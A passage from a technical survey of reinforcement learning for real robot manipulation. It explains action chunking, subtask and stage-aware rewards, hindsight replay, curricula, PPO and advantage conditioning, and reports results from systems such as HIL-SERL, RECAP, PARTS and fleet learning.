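The right-hand side resembles an n-step return, but it sets the value of the whole chunk, not just its first action. If a robot turns its wrist correctly and then fumbles, the fumble lowers the value of that sequence. The same turn followed by a clean grasp has a separate value.

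A network that imitates recorded behaviour generates several candidate chunks, and the robot executes the one with the highest Q-value. Li and colleagues tested this method on 25 simulated tasks with sparse rewards. They trained each policy on recorded data and then through a million steps of practice. The table gives final success rates for three versions that select actions in the same way.

| Method | Three cubes | Four cubes | All 25 tasks |
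|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One-step returns | 23% | 12% | 63% |
| n-step returns | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Q-chunking | 64% | 73% | 86% |

Some of the gain probably came from better exploration. Early in training, the arm often paused when it didn't use chunks. With chunks, it moved more smoothly and reached more positions, so it was more likely to find a reward.

These results used chunks of five actions, which would still leave 6,000 decisions in the ten-minute task. In a separate test on the three-cube tasks, a variant of the method worked best with chunks of ten. With chunks of 25, it learned faster at first but ended with a lower success rate, and with chunks of 50 it never succeeded. Reducing 30,000 decisions to 600 would require chunks of 50, so it may be too ambitious for this method.

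Committing to a chunk of actions delays a robot's reactions. If a mug slips just after a one-second chunk begins, the gripper continues with the planned movement until the chunk ends. The best policy that commits to chunks can therefore never outperform the best policy that reacts at every step. *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* (Song, Park and Lee, 2026) showed the trade-off between one-step and chunked learning in a small grid world. One-step learning made large errors far from the goal, while chunked learning spread the reward quickly but settled on wrong values for some states in between. The paper's method trains both kinds of Q-function and pulls the one-step estimates towards the chunked ones, most strongly where the chunked estimate is higher. The final policy still reacts at every step.

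Li, Park and Levine (2025) point out in *Decoupled Q-Chunking* that chunk values can also be too optimistic, because the recorded actions may depend on events during the chunk. Suppose a mug rocks left or right with equal probability and a human operator always follows it. Every recording of the leftward movement ends in success, so that chunk gets a value of 1. A robot that commits to that chunk before the mug moves succeeds only half the time. Their method learns values for long chunks but trains the policy to choose only the first few actions before looking again. In six difficult simulated environments, it outperformed the other methods they tried.

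Action chunking is a simple form of hierarchical reinforcement learning. In a more general version, a high-level policy chooses a skill, such as grasping a mug, and a low-level policy carries it out while reacting to new images. The high-level policy might then make only ten decisions in a ten-minute task. In the options framework, the robot can also learn when each skill can start and when it should stop. Training both levels together is often unstable, because the results of choosing a skill change as the skill improves. For example, the high-level policy may learn to avoid grasping while the grasping skill is still poor. Some methods prevent this instability by freezing the skills, but the robot then cannot improve them through practice.

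### Practising only the stage that fails

A task with several stages succeeds only if every stage does. Suppose three stages succeed independently 90, 30 and 40 per cent of the time. The whole task then succeeds in 11 per cent of attempts. Raising the second stage from 30 to 40 per cent raises the overall success rate to only 14 per cent. For the difference between the two overall rates to reach twice its standard error, the robot needs about 680 complete attempts with each version of the policy. With a separate reward for the second stage, it needs about 180 attempts with each version, and each attempt is shorter.

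Su, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Pretraining to Proficiency*, built a system called PARTS that trains only the stages where an existing policy fails. They started with the VLA π0.5, fine-tuned it on demonstrations of each task, and then froze its weights. Training works as follows:

1. A person watches the policy, identifies the subtasks where it fails, and writes a contract for each one. The contract specifies where an attempt starts, which movements learning may change, what counts as success, and how much the robot may move before the attempt ends.
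2. Coding agents based on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra turn the contract into three programs. One detects when the subtask begins, one checks success, and one resets the scene if the robot can do so.
3. During the subtask, a small network adds limited corrections to the VLA's actions. It receives a reward of 1 or 0 for that subtask alone.
4. For subtasks with few successes, new networks periodically train on all the successful attempts and a sample of the failures, and then continue practising.

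In the finished system, the VLA takes over again after each subtask. In the LEGO-sorting task, the VLA had learned from larger bricks and often didn't close the gripper far enough. The contract therefore let the network change only how far the gripper opened. The arm earned the reward by lifting the brick at least 5 centimetres and holding it for one second. After 17 minutes of practice, the robot sorted 82 per cent of the bricks before the deadline, up from 54 per cent.

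The clearest comparison used a task in which an arm unplugged a cable from one router and plugged it into another. The base policy already unplugged the cable reliably, so PARTS trained only the insertion, for 29 minutes. The other reinforcement learning methods had the same robot time, and each method was then tested on 20 attempts.

| Method | What it trained | Success rate | Average time when successful |
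|---|---|---:|---:|
| Base policy | Demonstrations only | 50% | 35.8 s |
| EXPO-FT | The VLA and a network that edits its actions | 20% | 41.1 s |
| DSRL | The random noise fed to the VLA | 65% | 21.0 s |
| RLT | A network for everything after a handover | 70% | 24.0 s |
| PARTS | Corrections during insertion | 95% | 20.1 s |

The improvement over the base policy is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between 19 successes and RLT's 14 is less conclusive. EXPO-FT normally also uses human corrections, which this comparison left out. PARTS benefited from a person's analysis of where the policy failed, so its advantage reflects that knowledge as well as the learning algorithm.

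In the hardest task, two arms had to open a charging case, insert two earbuds and close it. Success rose from about 10 to 40 per cent, judging by the published averages. A seated earbud looks much like one resting on the case, so a person checked the automatic labels. People also had to remove seated earbuds from the case and pick up any that fell on the floor.

Whole tasks took 600 to 3,600 control steps, while the subtasks usually took 90 to 450. This approach would save much less practice if failures were spread evenly across the whole task.

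A robot can also complete a subtask in a way that spoils the next one. If the arm picks up an earbud at an awkward angle, a simple grasp test gives it full reward even though the insertion will probably fail. Su and colleagues therefore included readiness for the next stage in the success test. For example, preparing the case counted as a success only if the lid was open and the gripper held the case at a suitable angle. This requires the person writing the test to anticipate what the next stage needs. An engineer could instead use the next stage's value function to reward the final state, but errors in that function would then become errors in the reward.

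Practising subtasks separately creates another mismatch. To save time, the robot repeatedly practised inserting earbuds from similar positions, so its corrections could work from those positions but fail from the more varied ones in the full task. Training new networks on successes from many attempts reduced this problem. Without that step, success rates fell for both the subtasks and the full task.

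### Rewards that recognise the stage

A robot can also practise the whole task while a reward model tracks its current stage. This avoids using elapsed time to measure progress, which can give the same state different labels in different demonstrations. *SARM* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that a fully flattened T-shirt could have a progress label anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, depending on how long each part of the demonstration took.

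For SARM, people marked where each stage began and ended in the demonstrations. Software then gave each stage a fixed share of the progress scale, equal to its average share of the time. For a frame in stage $k$, the target is

$$y_t = P_{k-1} + \bar{\alpha}_k \tau_t$$

where $P_{k-1}$ is the total share of the earlier stages, $\bar{\alpha}_k$ is the share of the present stage, and $\tau_t$ rises from 0 to 1 during that stage. Suppose picking up the shirt takes 10 per cent of the time on average, flattening 50, folding 30 and putting it away 10. A shirt halfway through folding then always gets 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75, even if flattening took three times as long as usual. Within a stage, the target still rises with time, so a fumble during folding counts as progress.

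SARM uses one network to predict the stage of a task and another that uses this prediction to estimate progress within the stage. It correctly sorted 35 of 36 real attempts into successes, partial successes and failures, compared with 27 for ReWiND. Chen and colleagues then used SARM's scores to improve imitation learning, without trial and error, by giving more weight to demonstrated movements that made progress. The resulting policy folded a crumpled shirt in 8 of 12 attempts, while ordinary imitation of the same 200 hours of demonstrations never succeeded.

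*SARM2* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) removes the need to define new stages for every task. Its stage estimator recognises 21 basic actions, such as pulling or pouring, that recur across tasks. The researchers also used the model for reinforcement learning on real arms. All the policies in the table started from the same checkpoint and went through three rounds of practice.

| Reward during practice | Fold flat shorts | Fold crumpled shorts | Clean a whiteboard |
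|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before practice | 7/12 | 4/12 | 10/20 |
| Success at the end only | 7/12 | 2/12 | 11/20 |
| Robometer, fine-tuned | 10/12 | 5/12 | 13/20 |
| SARM2 | 12/12 | 8/12 | 18/20 |

Flattening crumpled shorts took about three minutes, and Chen and colleagues argue that a single reward at the end could not show which movements had helped. Successes fell from four to two, which could easily be chance, but rewards given only at the end produced almost no improvement on any of the tasks. SARM2 still needed people to annotate about 100 of the robot's own attempts and to reset the scene.

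Misidentifying the stage can produce a large false reward. In the T-shirt example, a half-flattened shirt has a progress value of 0.35. If the model mistakes it for a shirt at the start of folding, estimated progress jumps to 0.60, and whatever the arm just did earns a reward of 0.25. SARM2 has an extra category for when it is uncertain, which may prevent some of these jumps.

One image isn't always enough to identify the stage of a task. A closed drawer, for example, looks the same before and after a robot puts a spoon inside. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that a longer history helps to resolve such cases. Robot policies also face this ambiguity, and *PACE* (2026) studied a task in which a robot repeatedly passed through the same area and sometimes carried out the wrong stage. Its policy tracks progress through the demonstrated stages.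 The policy succeeded in 90 per cent of attempts at real two-step tasks, compared with 40 per cent for an earlier method, and most of the gain came from its memory.

The list of stages may be wrong. Liang and colleagues warn that a model that writes its own plan can produce a smoothly rising score for the wrong procedure. The order of the stages matters too. *RoboLongR* (2026) trained its reward model partly on examples with shuffled stages. Leaving out these examples lowered average success in simulation from 31.8 to 24.3 per cent.

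### Changing the goal after the attempt

Hindsight experience replay treats a failed attempt as a successful attempt at a different goal. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) used policies that receive the goal as an input, such as a target position for a box. The reward at each step is 0 if the box is close enough to the goal and −1 otherwise.

Suppose an arm has 50 steps to push a box to within 7 centimetres of a target 30 centimetres away. The box stops after 18 centimetres.

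1. The box never comes close enough to the target, so every step earns −1 and the return is −50 without discounting.
2. Software stores the attempt with its original target.
3. It also stores a copy in which the target is the place where the box stopped. If the box came within 7 centimetres of that place on step 31, the first 30 steps of the copy earn −1 and the last 20 earn 0.
4. Q-learning, or another algorithm that can learn from actions chosen for a different purpose, trains on both versions.

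The copy is valid evidence because the target affected what the arm did, but not how the box responded. The arm did push the box 18 centimetres. Since the target is an input to the network, learning to reach nearby places can help the policy reach more distant ones later.

Replacing the target with a place that the object reached later in the same attempt worked best, particularly with four or eight such copies of each step. The object may reach the new target only a few steps after an action, so the reward has fewer steps to pass back through. Only this version almost completely solved a task in which the arm hit a puck towards a target beyond the arm's reach.

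In simulation, the learning algorithm solved pushing, sliding and lifting almost perfectly with hindsight replay, but solved none of them without it. Hindsight replay helped even when the target was always the same. Training with simple distance-based rewards failed on every task, and some of the resulting policies learned not to touch the box. On a physical robot, the lifting policy first succeeded in two of five attempts. After further training in simulation with small errors added to the positions, it succeeded in all five.

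The method requires software that can identify which goal an attempt achieved. This is easy when the goal is an object's position, but the robot learns little from some outcomes. If the arm never touches the box, the copied attempt is labeled a success at leaving the box where it was. If the robot folds a shirt badly, the copy is labeled a success at producing that exact crumpled shape, which is not a useful goal. When a goal specifies only position, an attempt can also count as a success even if the robot spills a drink or dents the box.

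Hindsight replay can also overrate actions that succeed by luck. Suppose a robot pushes a puck, which bounces off an unseen bump and stops in a corner. Hindsight replay stores the push as a successful way to reach that corner, although it would usually fail. It assigns other goals to attempts that miss the corner, so the stored successes make the push look more reliable than it is. *ARCHER* (2018) calls this hindsight bias and changes the rewards to counter it.

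*Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017) used hindsight replay to train with a reward that indicated only whether the robot had reached the goal. *Grounding Hindsight Instructions in Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2022) replaced target positions with written instructions. If a robot picks up the blue block instead of the red one, the method can label its copy of the attempt with an instruction to pick up the blue block. This extends hindsight replay to goals that are easier to name than to measure, but it requires a source of correct descriptions of what the robot did.

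### Starting closer to success

Suppose a task takes 20 decisions, the robot gets each one right 80 per cent of the time, and one mistake ruins the attempt. If the robot starts from the beginning, it succeeds in about 1 per cent of attempts. If it starts with only five decisions left, it succeeds in 33 per cent. Once those last five decisions are reliable, attempts can start five decisions earlier, so the robot has only those five new decisions to learn. Engineers call this gradual increase in difficulty a curriculum.

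Popov and colleagues started training attempts partway through a brick-stacking task. Similarly, to teach an arm to lift a box, Andrychowicz and colleagues began half of the training attempts from one recorded state in which the gripper already held the box. They later found that this was unnecessary if some targets were on the table, where the arm could push the box to them. *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017) tested the same task without that starting state. Hindsight replay alone always failed, but adding demonstrations made learning possible.

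A real arm can start partway through a task if a person arranges the objects or an existing policy completes the earlier stages. The robot must also practise from ordinary starting states, because a policy that always begins with the box in its gripper never learns to pick it up.

Human corrections can give the robot a new starting point partway through an attempt. If a peg jams after 100 of 1,000 steps, the robot may spend most of the remaining 900 jammed. In the system built by Luo and colleagues, an operator can take over, free the arm and return control to the policy. The robot then spends its time in states from which it can still succeed. However, if the algorithm treats the rescue as part of the robot's own attempt, the eventual reward can raise the estimated value of the jammed state. The policy may then learn to get stuck in places where people usually help.

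### What each approach needs to know

The four approaches require different knowledge before training begins.

| Approach | Knowledge required | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Action chunks | A suitable chunk length, and usually recordings of sensible movements | The scene changes during a chunk |
| Subtasks and stages | What the stages are and how to recognise success or progress in each | The stage is wrong, or its result spoils the next |
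| Changed goals | How to describe goals and tell which one the robot achieved | The achieved goals are useless or depend on luck |
| Changed starting points | Useful intermediate states and a way to reach them | Practice differs from the full task |

Action chunking requires the least task-specific knowledge, which makes it practical for general-purpose robot policies. Defining subtasks usually requires the most, although coding agents can now write much of the software. Hindsight replay suits tasks with many possible target positions. Changing the starting point is easiest in simulation. PARTS combines chunked values, separate subtask rewards and practice from intermediate states, but Su and colleagues did not measure how much each contributed.

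## Training real robots on measured outcomes

An advantage estimate affects a robot only when an algorithm uses it to update the policy network's weights. The algorithm can make good actions more probable, shift actions toward higher Q-values, or label recorded actions as good or bad while the policy learns to copy them. Researchers have used all three approaches on real robots, with practice lasting from about an hour to several days.

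### How credit changes a policy

The most direct approach raises the probability of an action with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of one with a negative advantage. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used version, takes several training steps on each batch of attempts but limits how far they can move the policy. It compares an action's new probability with its probability when the robot chose it, and maximizes the average of the second expression:

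$$\rho = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}, \qquad \min\big(\rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

The clip function keeps $\rho$ between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. In the mug example, the policy turned the wrist 40 per cent of the time, and the turn had an advantage of +0.24. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, raising its probability above 48 per cent does not increase the objective further. The robot has to make new attempts with the updated policy before each new round of PPO training.

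A policy can also climb a Q-function. The Q-network estimates a value for any action, including ones the robot has never tried, so an algorithm can calculate which small change to an action would raise the estimate. If the gripper is moving at 20 millimetres a second and the network rates 22 slightly higher, training adjusts the policy to move slightly faster. For a policy that outputs a single action $\pi_\theta(s)$, the direction of the change is

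$$\nabla_\theta\, Q\big(s,\pi_\theta(s)\big) = \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(s)\;\nabla_a Q(s,a)\big|_{a=\pi_\theta(s)}$$

This approach can reuse old attempts and human demonstrations, which saves robot time. However, the Q-network's value estimates for unfamiliar actions may be badly wrong, and the policy will move towards any action whose value the network overestimates.

Advantage conditioning trains the policy with supervised learning. The policy learns to copy every recorded action, good or bad, with an extra input that indicates whether the action's advantage was high. When the robot runs, software always sets this input to "high", so the policy produces actions like the recorded ones that had high advantage.

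### Staying close to a reference policy

Repeated training on the same attempts can push a policy towards actions that the data say little about. A KL penalty limits this by keeping the policy close to a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the one that collected the data. In each state, the goal is to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[A^{\text{ref}}(s,a)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

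where $A^{\text{ref}}$ is the advantage under the reference policy. Setting the derivative for each action's probability to zero, while requiring the probabilities to add up to 1, gives

$$\log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = \frac{A^{\text{ref}}(s,a)}{\beta} + \text{constant}$$

and therefore

$$\hat\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{Z(s)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{A^{\text{ref}}(s,a)}{\beta}\right)$$

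The factor $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best policy is thus the reference policy with each action reweighted by the exponential of its advantage. For the mug, where going straight down has an advantage of −0.16, the weight $\beta$ determines how much more often the arm turns its wrist:

| $\beta$ | Probability of turning the wrist |
|---:|---:|
| Reference policy | 40% |
| 1 | 50% |
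| 0.2 | 83% |
| 0.05 | over 99.9% |

An action that the reference policy never takes keeps a probability of zero, however good it would be, so the reference policy has to take useful actions at least occasionally.

Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) approximates this solution by training the policy to imitate recorded actions, each weighted by $\exp(A/\beta)$. Amin and colleagues object that AWR discards or nearly ignores much of the data, because actions with a low advantage get very small weights.

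Their own method relies on a related result. If any increasing function of the advantage replaces the exponential, the new policy is still guaranteed to be at least as good as the reference. One possible choice is the probability that an action receives a label $I$, meaning "improvement". By Bayes' rule,

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid I,s) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\;p(I \mid s,a)}{p(I \mid s)}$$

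The right-hand side is the reference policy reweighted towards actions likely to receive the label. The left-hand side is the distribution of labelled actions, which a network can learn by copying actions with the label as an input. Supplying the label then produces the improved policy, without the need to calculate the probability of an action.

In practice, an action gets the label if its advantage exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0, only the wrist turn gets the label, so the improved policy always turns the wrist. With a threshold of −0.2, both actions get it and the policy doesn't change. Like $\beta$, the threshold controls how much the policy changes.

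### HIL-SERL: an hour or two of practice with corrections

HIL-SERL, the system that Luo and colleagues built in 2024, climbs a Q-function. Setting up and training a new task works as follows:

1. An operator steers the arm to collect about 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes around five minutes. These train a success classifier, which generally reaches an accuracy above 95 per cent.
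2. The operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations.
3. The robot practises, and the operator takes over with a 3D mouse when it gets stuck. These corrections are frequent at first and become rarer as the policy improves.
4. Each training batch takes half its data from the demonstrations and corrections and half from the robot's practice. The Q-function learns by temporal-difference updates, and the policy then maximizes

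$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s,a)\big] + \alpha\,\mathcal{H}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

The entropy $\mathcal{H}$ measures the randomness of the policy's actions, so the second term keeps the robot exploring. A separate network chooses whether to open, close or hold the gripper, because these choices are discrete and can't be adjusted in small steps.

Luo and colleagues compared this with HG-DAgger, an imitation method that also copies human corrections. Both methods had the same number of episodes and a similar amount of human help, except when whipping a block out of a Jenga tower and flipping an object in a pan. Corrections were impractical for those two tasks, so the imitation policies learned from 50 and 200 demonstrations, respectively. The table gives some of the results, each from 100 trials.

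| Task | Practice | Imitation success | HIL-SERL success | Imitation time | HIL-SERL time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Insert a memory module | 1.5 h | 29% | 100% | 8.3 s | 4.8 s |
| Pick up and insert a USB plug | 2.5 h | 26% | 100% | 13.4 s | 6.7 s |
| Assemble a car dashboard | 2 h | 41% | 100% | 20.3 s | 8.8 s |
| Pass an object between two arms | 2.5 h | 79% | 100% | 16.1 s | 13.6 s |
| Fit a timing belt | 6 h | 2% | 100% | 9.1 s | 7.2 s |
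| Whip out a Jenga block | 1.25 h | 8% | 100% | – | – |

Every task except the timing belt took 1 to 2.5 hours of practice. Success averaged 100 per cent, compared with 49.7 per cent for imitation, and the average time was 5.4 seconds rather than 9.6. Discounting explains much of the extra speed because it favours quick successes, whereas imitation copies the operator's pace. Both methods received similar human help on most tasks, so the comparison is good evidence that learning from outcomes contributed to the improvement.

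The robot still depended on human demonstrations and corrections. Without either, it never succeeded on any of the three tasks in this test. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, it learned to flip an object in a pan every time, but it inserted the memory module in only 48 per cent of trials and never assembled the dashboard. The tasks were also short, and some began with the part already in the gripper. To assemble a whole shelf, Luo and colleagues trained a separate policy for each panel and linked the policies with scripted movements. This method succeeded in all ten trials, while imitation succeeded in one.

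HIL-SERL did much worse in a later test. In *ReF-HIL*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) adapted its public code to another arm and trained HIL-SERL on five new tasks, with 20 demonstrations for each. It succeeded in 16.7 per cent of trials at pushing a T-shaped block into place, 6.7 per cent at fitting a gear, 1.7 per cent at unscrewing a cap, and never at inserting a plug or routing cables. HG-DAgger did better on all five tasks, reversing the 2024 ranking. The new method, ReF-HIL, succeeded in 91.7 to 100 per cent of trials.

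ReF-HIL reached a success rate of 90 per cent after only 18 to 63 minutes of practice, so HIL-SERL might have improved with more time. But the values HIL-SERL learns seem to be a weakness at this stage. On cable routing, ReF-HIL trains a separate value function on successful human data and uses it to stop the main one from underestimating the value of the operator's actions. After five minutes, ReF-HIL's estimates differed from the actual return on a successful attempt by an average of 0.136. Without the separate function, the average difference was 0.648, mostly because the network hadn't yet learned that early actions led to success, and the final success rate fell from 95 to 46.7 per cent. These results suggest that HIL-SERL's perfect scores depended on the tasks, the amount of practice and perhaps the skill of the operators.

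### π\*0.6: labelling each chunk with its advantage

HIL-SERL trains a small network for a task that lasts a few seconds. Amin and colleagues at the company Physical Intelligence wanted to improve a large VLA on tasks lasting 5 to 15 minutes, such as making espresso and folding laundry. Their method, RECAP, uses advantage conditioning, and the resulting model is called π\*0.6. The results below are the company's own, presented at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in July 2026.

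#### From a result to a label

A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Every step then gets the reward

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{on the last step of a success} \\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{on the last step of a failure} \\ -1 & \text{on every other step} \end{cases}$$

The return from any step of a successful attempt is therefore minus the number of steps left. The penalty $C_{\text{fail}}$ is large enough to give failures a low return, because the negative reward at each step can otherwise favor giving up early. If $C_{\text{fail}}$ exceeds the maximum length of an attempt, even the slowest success scores higher than the quickest failure.

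A value function learns to predict these returns from camera images and the written instruction. Because tasks differ greatly in length, each return is divided by the task's maximum episode length, which gives a number between −1 and 0. The scaled returns are grouped into 201 bins, and the value function learns to predict the probability of each bin, using the returns from complete attempts (Monte Carlo returns) as targets. The average of the bins' values, weighted by these probabilities, is the predicted return.

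For a ten-minute task of 30,000 steps, each evenly spaced bin would cover 150 steps, or three seconds. The average can still change by less than the width of one bin, because the network can shift a little probability from one bin to the next.

The advantage of an action chunk of $N$ steps is the reward during the chunk plus the change in value:

$$A = \sum_{k=t}^{t+N-1} r_k + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

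Here $o_t$ is what the robot observes at step $t$. Suppose the robot is folding a shirt and the value function predicts 400 steps to go. After a chunk of 50 steps, it predicts 300. The rewards during the chunk add up to −50, and the value has risen from −400 to −300, so

$$A = -50 + (-300) - (-400) = +50$$

The chunk saved 50 steps compared with what the value function predicted. If 350 steps had remained, as predicted, the advantage would have been 0. If the arm had crumpled the shirt and left 420 steps to go, the advantage would have been −70. The robot can therefore learn from mistakes in successful attempts and from good movements in failed ones.

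Software compares the advantage with a threshold for the task and adds either "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" to the policy's text input. Human corrections always get the positive label. Amin and colleagues accept that this is imperfect, since operators don't always choose the best movement and taking over can disrupt an attempt.

#### The training cycle

RECAP first trains the value function and the policy on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots. It then fine-tunes the policy on demonstrations of one target task, with every label set to positive. After that, each round has three steps:

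1. The robot attempts the task, sometimes with corrections, and a person labels the results.
2. The value function trains on all the data collected for the task so far.
3. Software labels the chunks with the new value function, and the policy trains on them.

Both networks start each round from their original pretrained weights because continuing from the previous round caused them to drift. A round used about 200 H100 GPU-hours on average, with a range of 20 to 520. The finished policy runs without the value function, so it is as fast as an ordinary VLA.

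#### Results on laundry, boxes and coffee

Training on data from the robot's own practice more than doubled throughput and roughly halved the failure rate on espresso making and the most varied laundry task, compared with a policy that had the same pretraining but had only copied demonstrations of the target task. Success rates exceeded 90 per cent on every task except the varied laundry. The robot's success rate at folding T-shirts and shorts was already close to the maximum before practice, and practice mainly made it faster. The company also had robots make espresso for 13 hours and fold unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption.

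Two rounds of practice on T-shirts, each with 300 attempts and no corrections, raised throughput by 50 per cent. Most of the gain in success came in the first round, and the second mainly made the robot faster. Box assembly used 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with corrections per round. Its throughput fell after the first round and doubled in the second, so a drop after one round does not show that the method has failed.

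A further experiment tested whether practice could remove one specific fault. A fold counted as a success only if the shirt's collar was centred and facing up. Each attempt began with the shirt laid out in a way that often made the original policy fail. After two rounds of 600 attempts without corrections, the robot succeeded 97 per cent of the time. Nobody had to show it the right movement, but the original policy must sometimes have succeeded, or there would have been no good folds to learn from.

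Amin and colleagues also trained policies with AWR and a version of PPO on the data that had produced the final T-shirt and shorts policy. Both methods had much lower throughput than RECAP and struggled to improve on the policy that had only copied demonstrations. The AWR policy succeeded reasonably often but worked slowly, and PPO was stable only when its updates were very small. RECAP made better use of stored attempts in this test, but the test is weak evidence about PPO in general, because PPO normally learns from fresh attempts by its current policy.

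RECAP still relies on people to label every attempt, correct some attempts and reset the scene. It has no special method for exploring, so new behaviour has to come from random variation in the policy or from the operator.

### Practice on 96 robots

A fleet can collect more attempts, but an operator has to watch a robot to correct it. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) tests a method that stops using corrections once the robots have a reasonable starting policy. It calls the general approach Collective Experience Learning. The two-armed robots share one policy based on the VLA π0, and each attempt adds to a common pool of experience.

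Training copies actions only from successful attempts, but failures determine which of them it copies most often:

1. When an attempt fails, software takes up to three seconds of video and joint positions from shortly before the end.
2. It searches the stored successes for sections where the scene and the arms looked similar, allowing for differences in speed, and typically keeps the ten best matches.
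3. It adds a second of movement before and after each match and raises the chance that training will select those actions.
4. The policy trains on the selected actions, and the robots receive the updated version.

If one robot drops a charger while moving it towards a box, the search may find another robot that held a charger in the same place and put it in successfully. The shared policy then gets extra training on that movement. This assigns credit without a value function, but only to the part of the attempt just before the end, so it misses a decisive mistake made a minute earlier.

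Copying successes is already a simple form of reinforcement learning. In the mug example, the wrist turn makes up 40 per cent of choices but 55 per cent of the choices in successful attempts, so copying only successes makes it more common. If $J$ is the success rate and each attempt has $T_c$ chunks, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{successes}}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big] = \frac{\nabla_\theta J}{T_c\,J}$$

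On average, copying successes therefore moves the policy in the direction that raises its success rate. The equation holds only if all the successes come from the current policy, but in practice the stored data also includes attempts by older versions.

The table gives success rates on two robots that had not contributed any training data, with 120 trials per task.

| Task | Robots in training | Before practice | After practice |
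|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Arrange flowers | 16 | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| Fold a T-shirt | 16 | 85.8% | 98.3% |
| Plug in a charger and put a phone in place | 16 | 60.0% | 97.5% |
| Assemble a stool | 32 | 81.7% | 93.3% |
| Pack a phone and accessories | 96 | 79.2% | 98.3% |

On every task, the final policy also succeeded more often than people steering the same kind of robot, by an average of 16.7 percentage points. The starting policies had already learned from demonstrations and human corrections, so these results don't show that a fleet could start learning without them.

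On phone packing, training with 16 robots reached 86.7 per cent, while training with eight left the policy worse than before. Each robot practised for the same length of time, so larger fleets also collected more data. The experiment therefore cannot separate the benefit of more attempts from the benefit of more varied robots.

The method was also sensitive to its settings. With 16 robots, copying all successes equally reduced the success rate on phone packing from 86.7 to 64.2 per cent. This was below the starting policy's 79.2 per cent, despite the theoretical argument for copying successes. Keeping only the matched sections, without the extra second on each side, reduced the rate to 57.5 per cent. Failure-guided selection helped, but a team with a small fleet could easily make its policy worse by choosing the wrong settings.

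*Learning from Fleet Experience* compares its method with its own version of RECAP, which reached 75.0 per cent on phone packing. That version had only one round of training, whereas Amin and colleagues found large gains from a second round of training on box assembly. The comparison therefore doesn't show which method would work better over a longer period.

### Choosing the next task instead of resetting

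In ordinary robot training, somebody has to restore the scene after each attempt. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Find Something You Can't Do* by having the robot choose another task that suits the scene as it is. They argue that a robot able to restore any scene would already have most of the skills it was supposed to learn. For example, recovering a mug from an awkward position can be harder than hanging it up.

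Their system, FIND, has eight tasks in four reversible pairs, such as opening and closing a drawer or hanging a mug on a stand and taking it off. It works as follows:

1. A vision-language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, looks at the scene and identifies which of the tasks are possible.
2. Software chooses one at random, favouring tasks with a low success rate over the last 20 attempts.
3. The robot attempts the task.
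4. The model compares images from before and after the attempt and decides whether it succeeded. This result becomes the reward and updates the success rate for that task.

Each task has a weight of $1-\hat p$, where $\hat p$ is its recent success rate, with a small minimum so that every task still gets some practice. If the robot succeeds at opening a drawer 90 per cent of the time and at stacking a cube 40 per cent of the time, the weights are 0.1 and 0.6, so it practises stacking 86 per cent of the time.

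The underlying VLA, π0.5, stays frozen. A small network learns to correct its actions to increase the value predicted by a Q-function, and the robot uses a correction only when the Q-function predicts that it will help. This check limits the damage an untrained correction network can do, but it depends on the accuracy of the Q-function.

Across five training runs, average success rose from 55 to 71.9 per cent, as judged by people. The vision-language model's judgements during training gave a similar final rate of 70.4 per cent, so there is no sign that the policies had learned to exploit its errors. In a separate check, the model judged all 100 pairs of images correctly.

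In one six-hour run, the robot made 456 attempts and needed help 30 times, or once every 12 minutes on average. In 21 of those cases it had dropped an object in a bad position, in seven it had pushed objects together so that they were hard to separate, and in two it had moved something out of reach. The longest period without help was 48 minutes. One person could probably look after several such robots, but they could not practise unattended overnight.

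The method also needs tasks that leave the robot able to start another useful task. For example, a robot can hang a mug back on its stand after taking it off, but it can't recover the coffee beans after making espresso. Fang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and also that the VLA must already be able to attempt every task in the library.

### KinetIQ Ascend: PPO on production tasks

Companies have a reason to train a robot on one task for days if it will then repeat that task thousands of times. *KinetIQ Ascend*, a post by the humanoid robot company Humanoid, describes this kind of training with PPO. The training uses fresh attempts by the current policy, unlike Amin and colleagues' comparison. The figures in the table are the company's own.

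| Task | Practice | Throughput | Success rate |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Move bearing rings to a conveyor | about 5 days | +42% | 60% to 67% of grasp attempts |
| Pick a bottle and hand it to a person | about 3 days | +85% | 80% to 98% |
| Lift a tote with both arms | about 4 days | +129% | 78% to 99% |

The reward has one signal for success and small penalties for errors that are easy to detect, such as a missed grasp. It has no penalty per step because discounting already makes faster success worth more. If the force at the wrist exceeds a safe limit, the attempt ends and software quickly reverses the arm's recent movements to pull it back. The attempt then earns no success reward, so the robot learns to avoid excessive force without a separate penalty.

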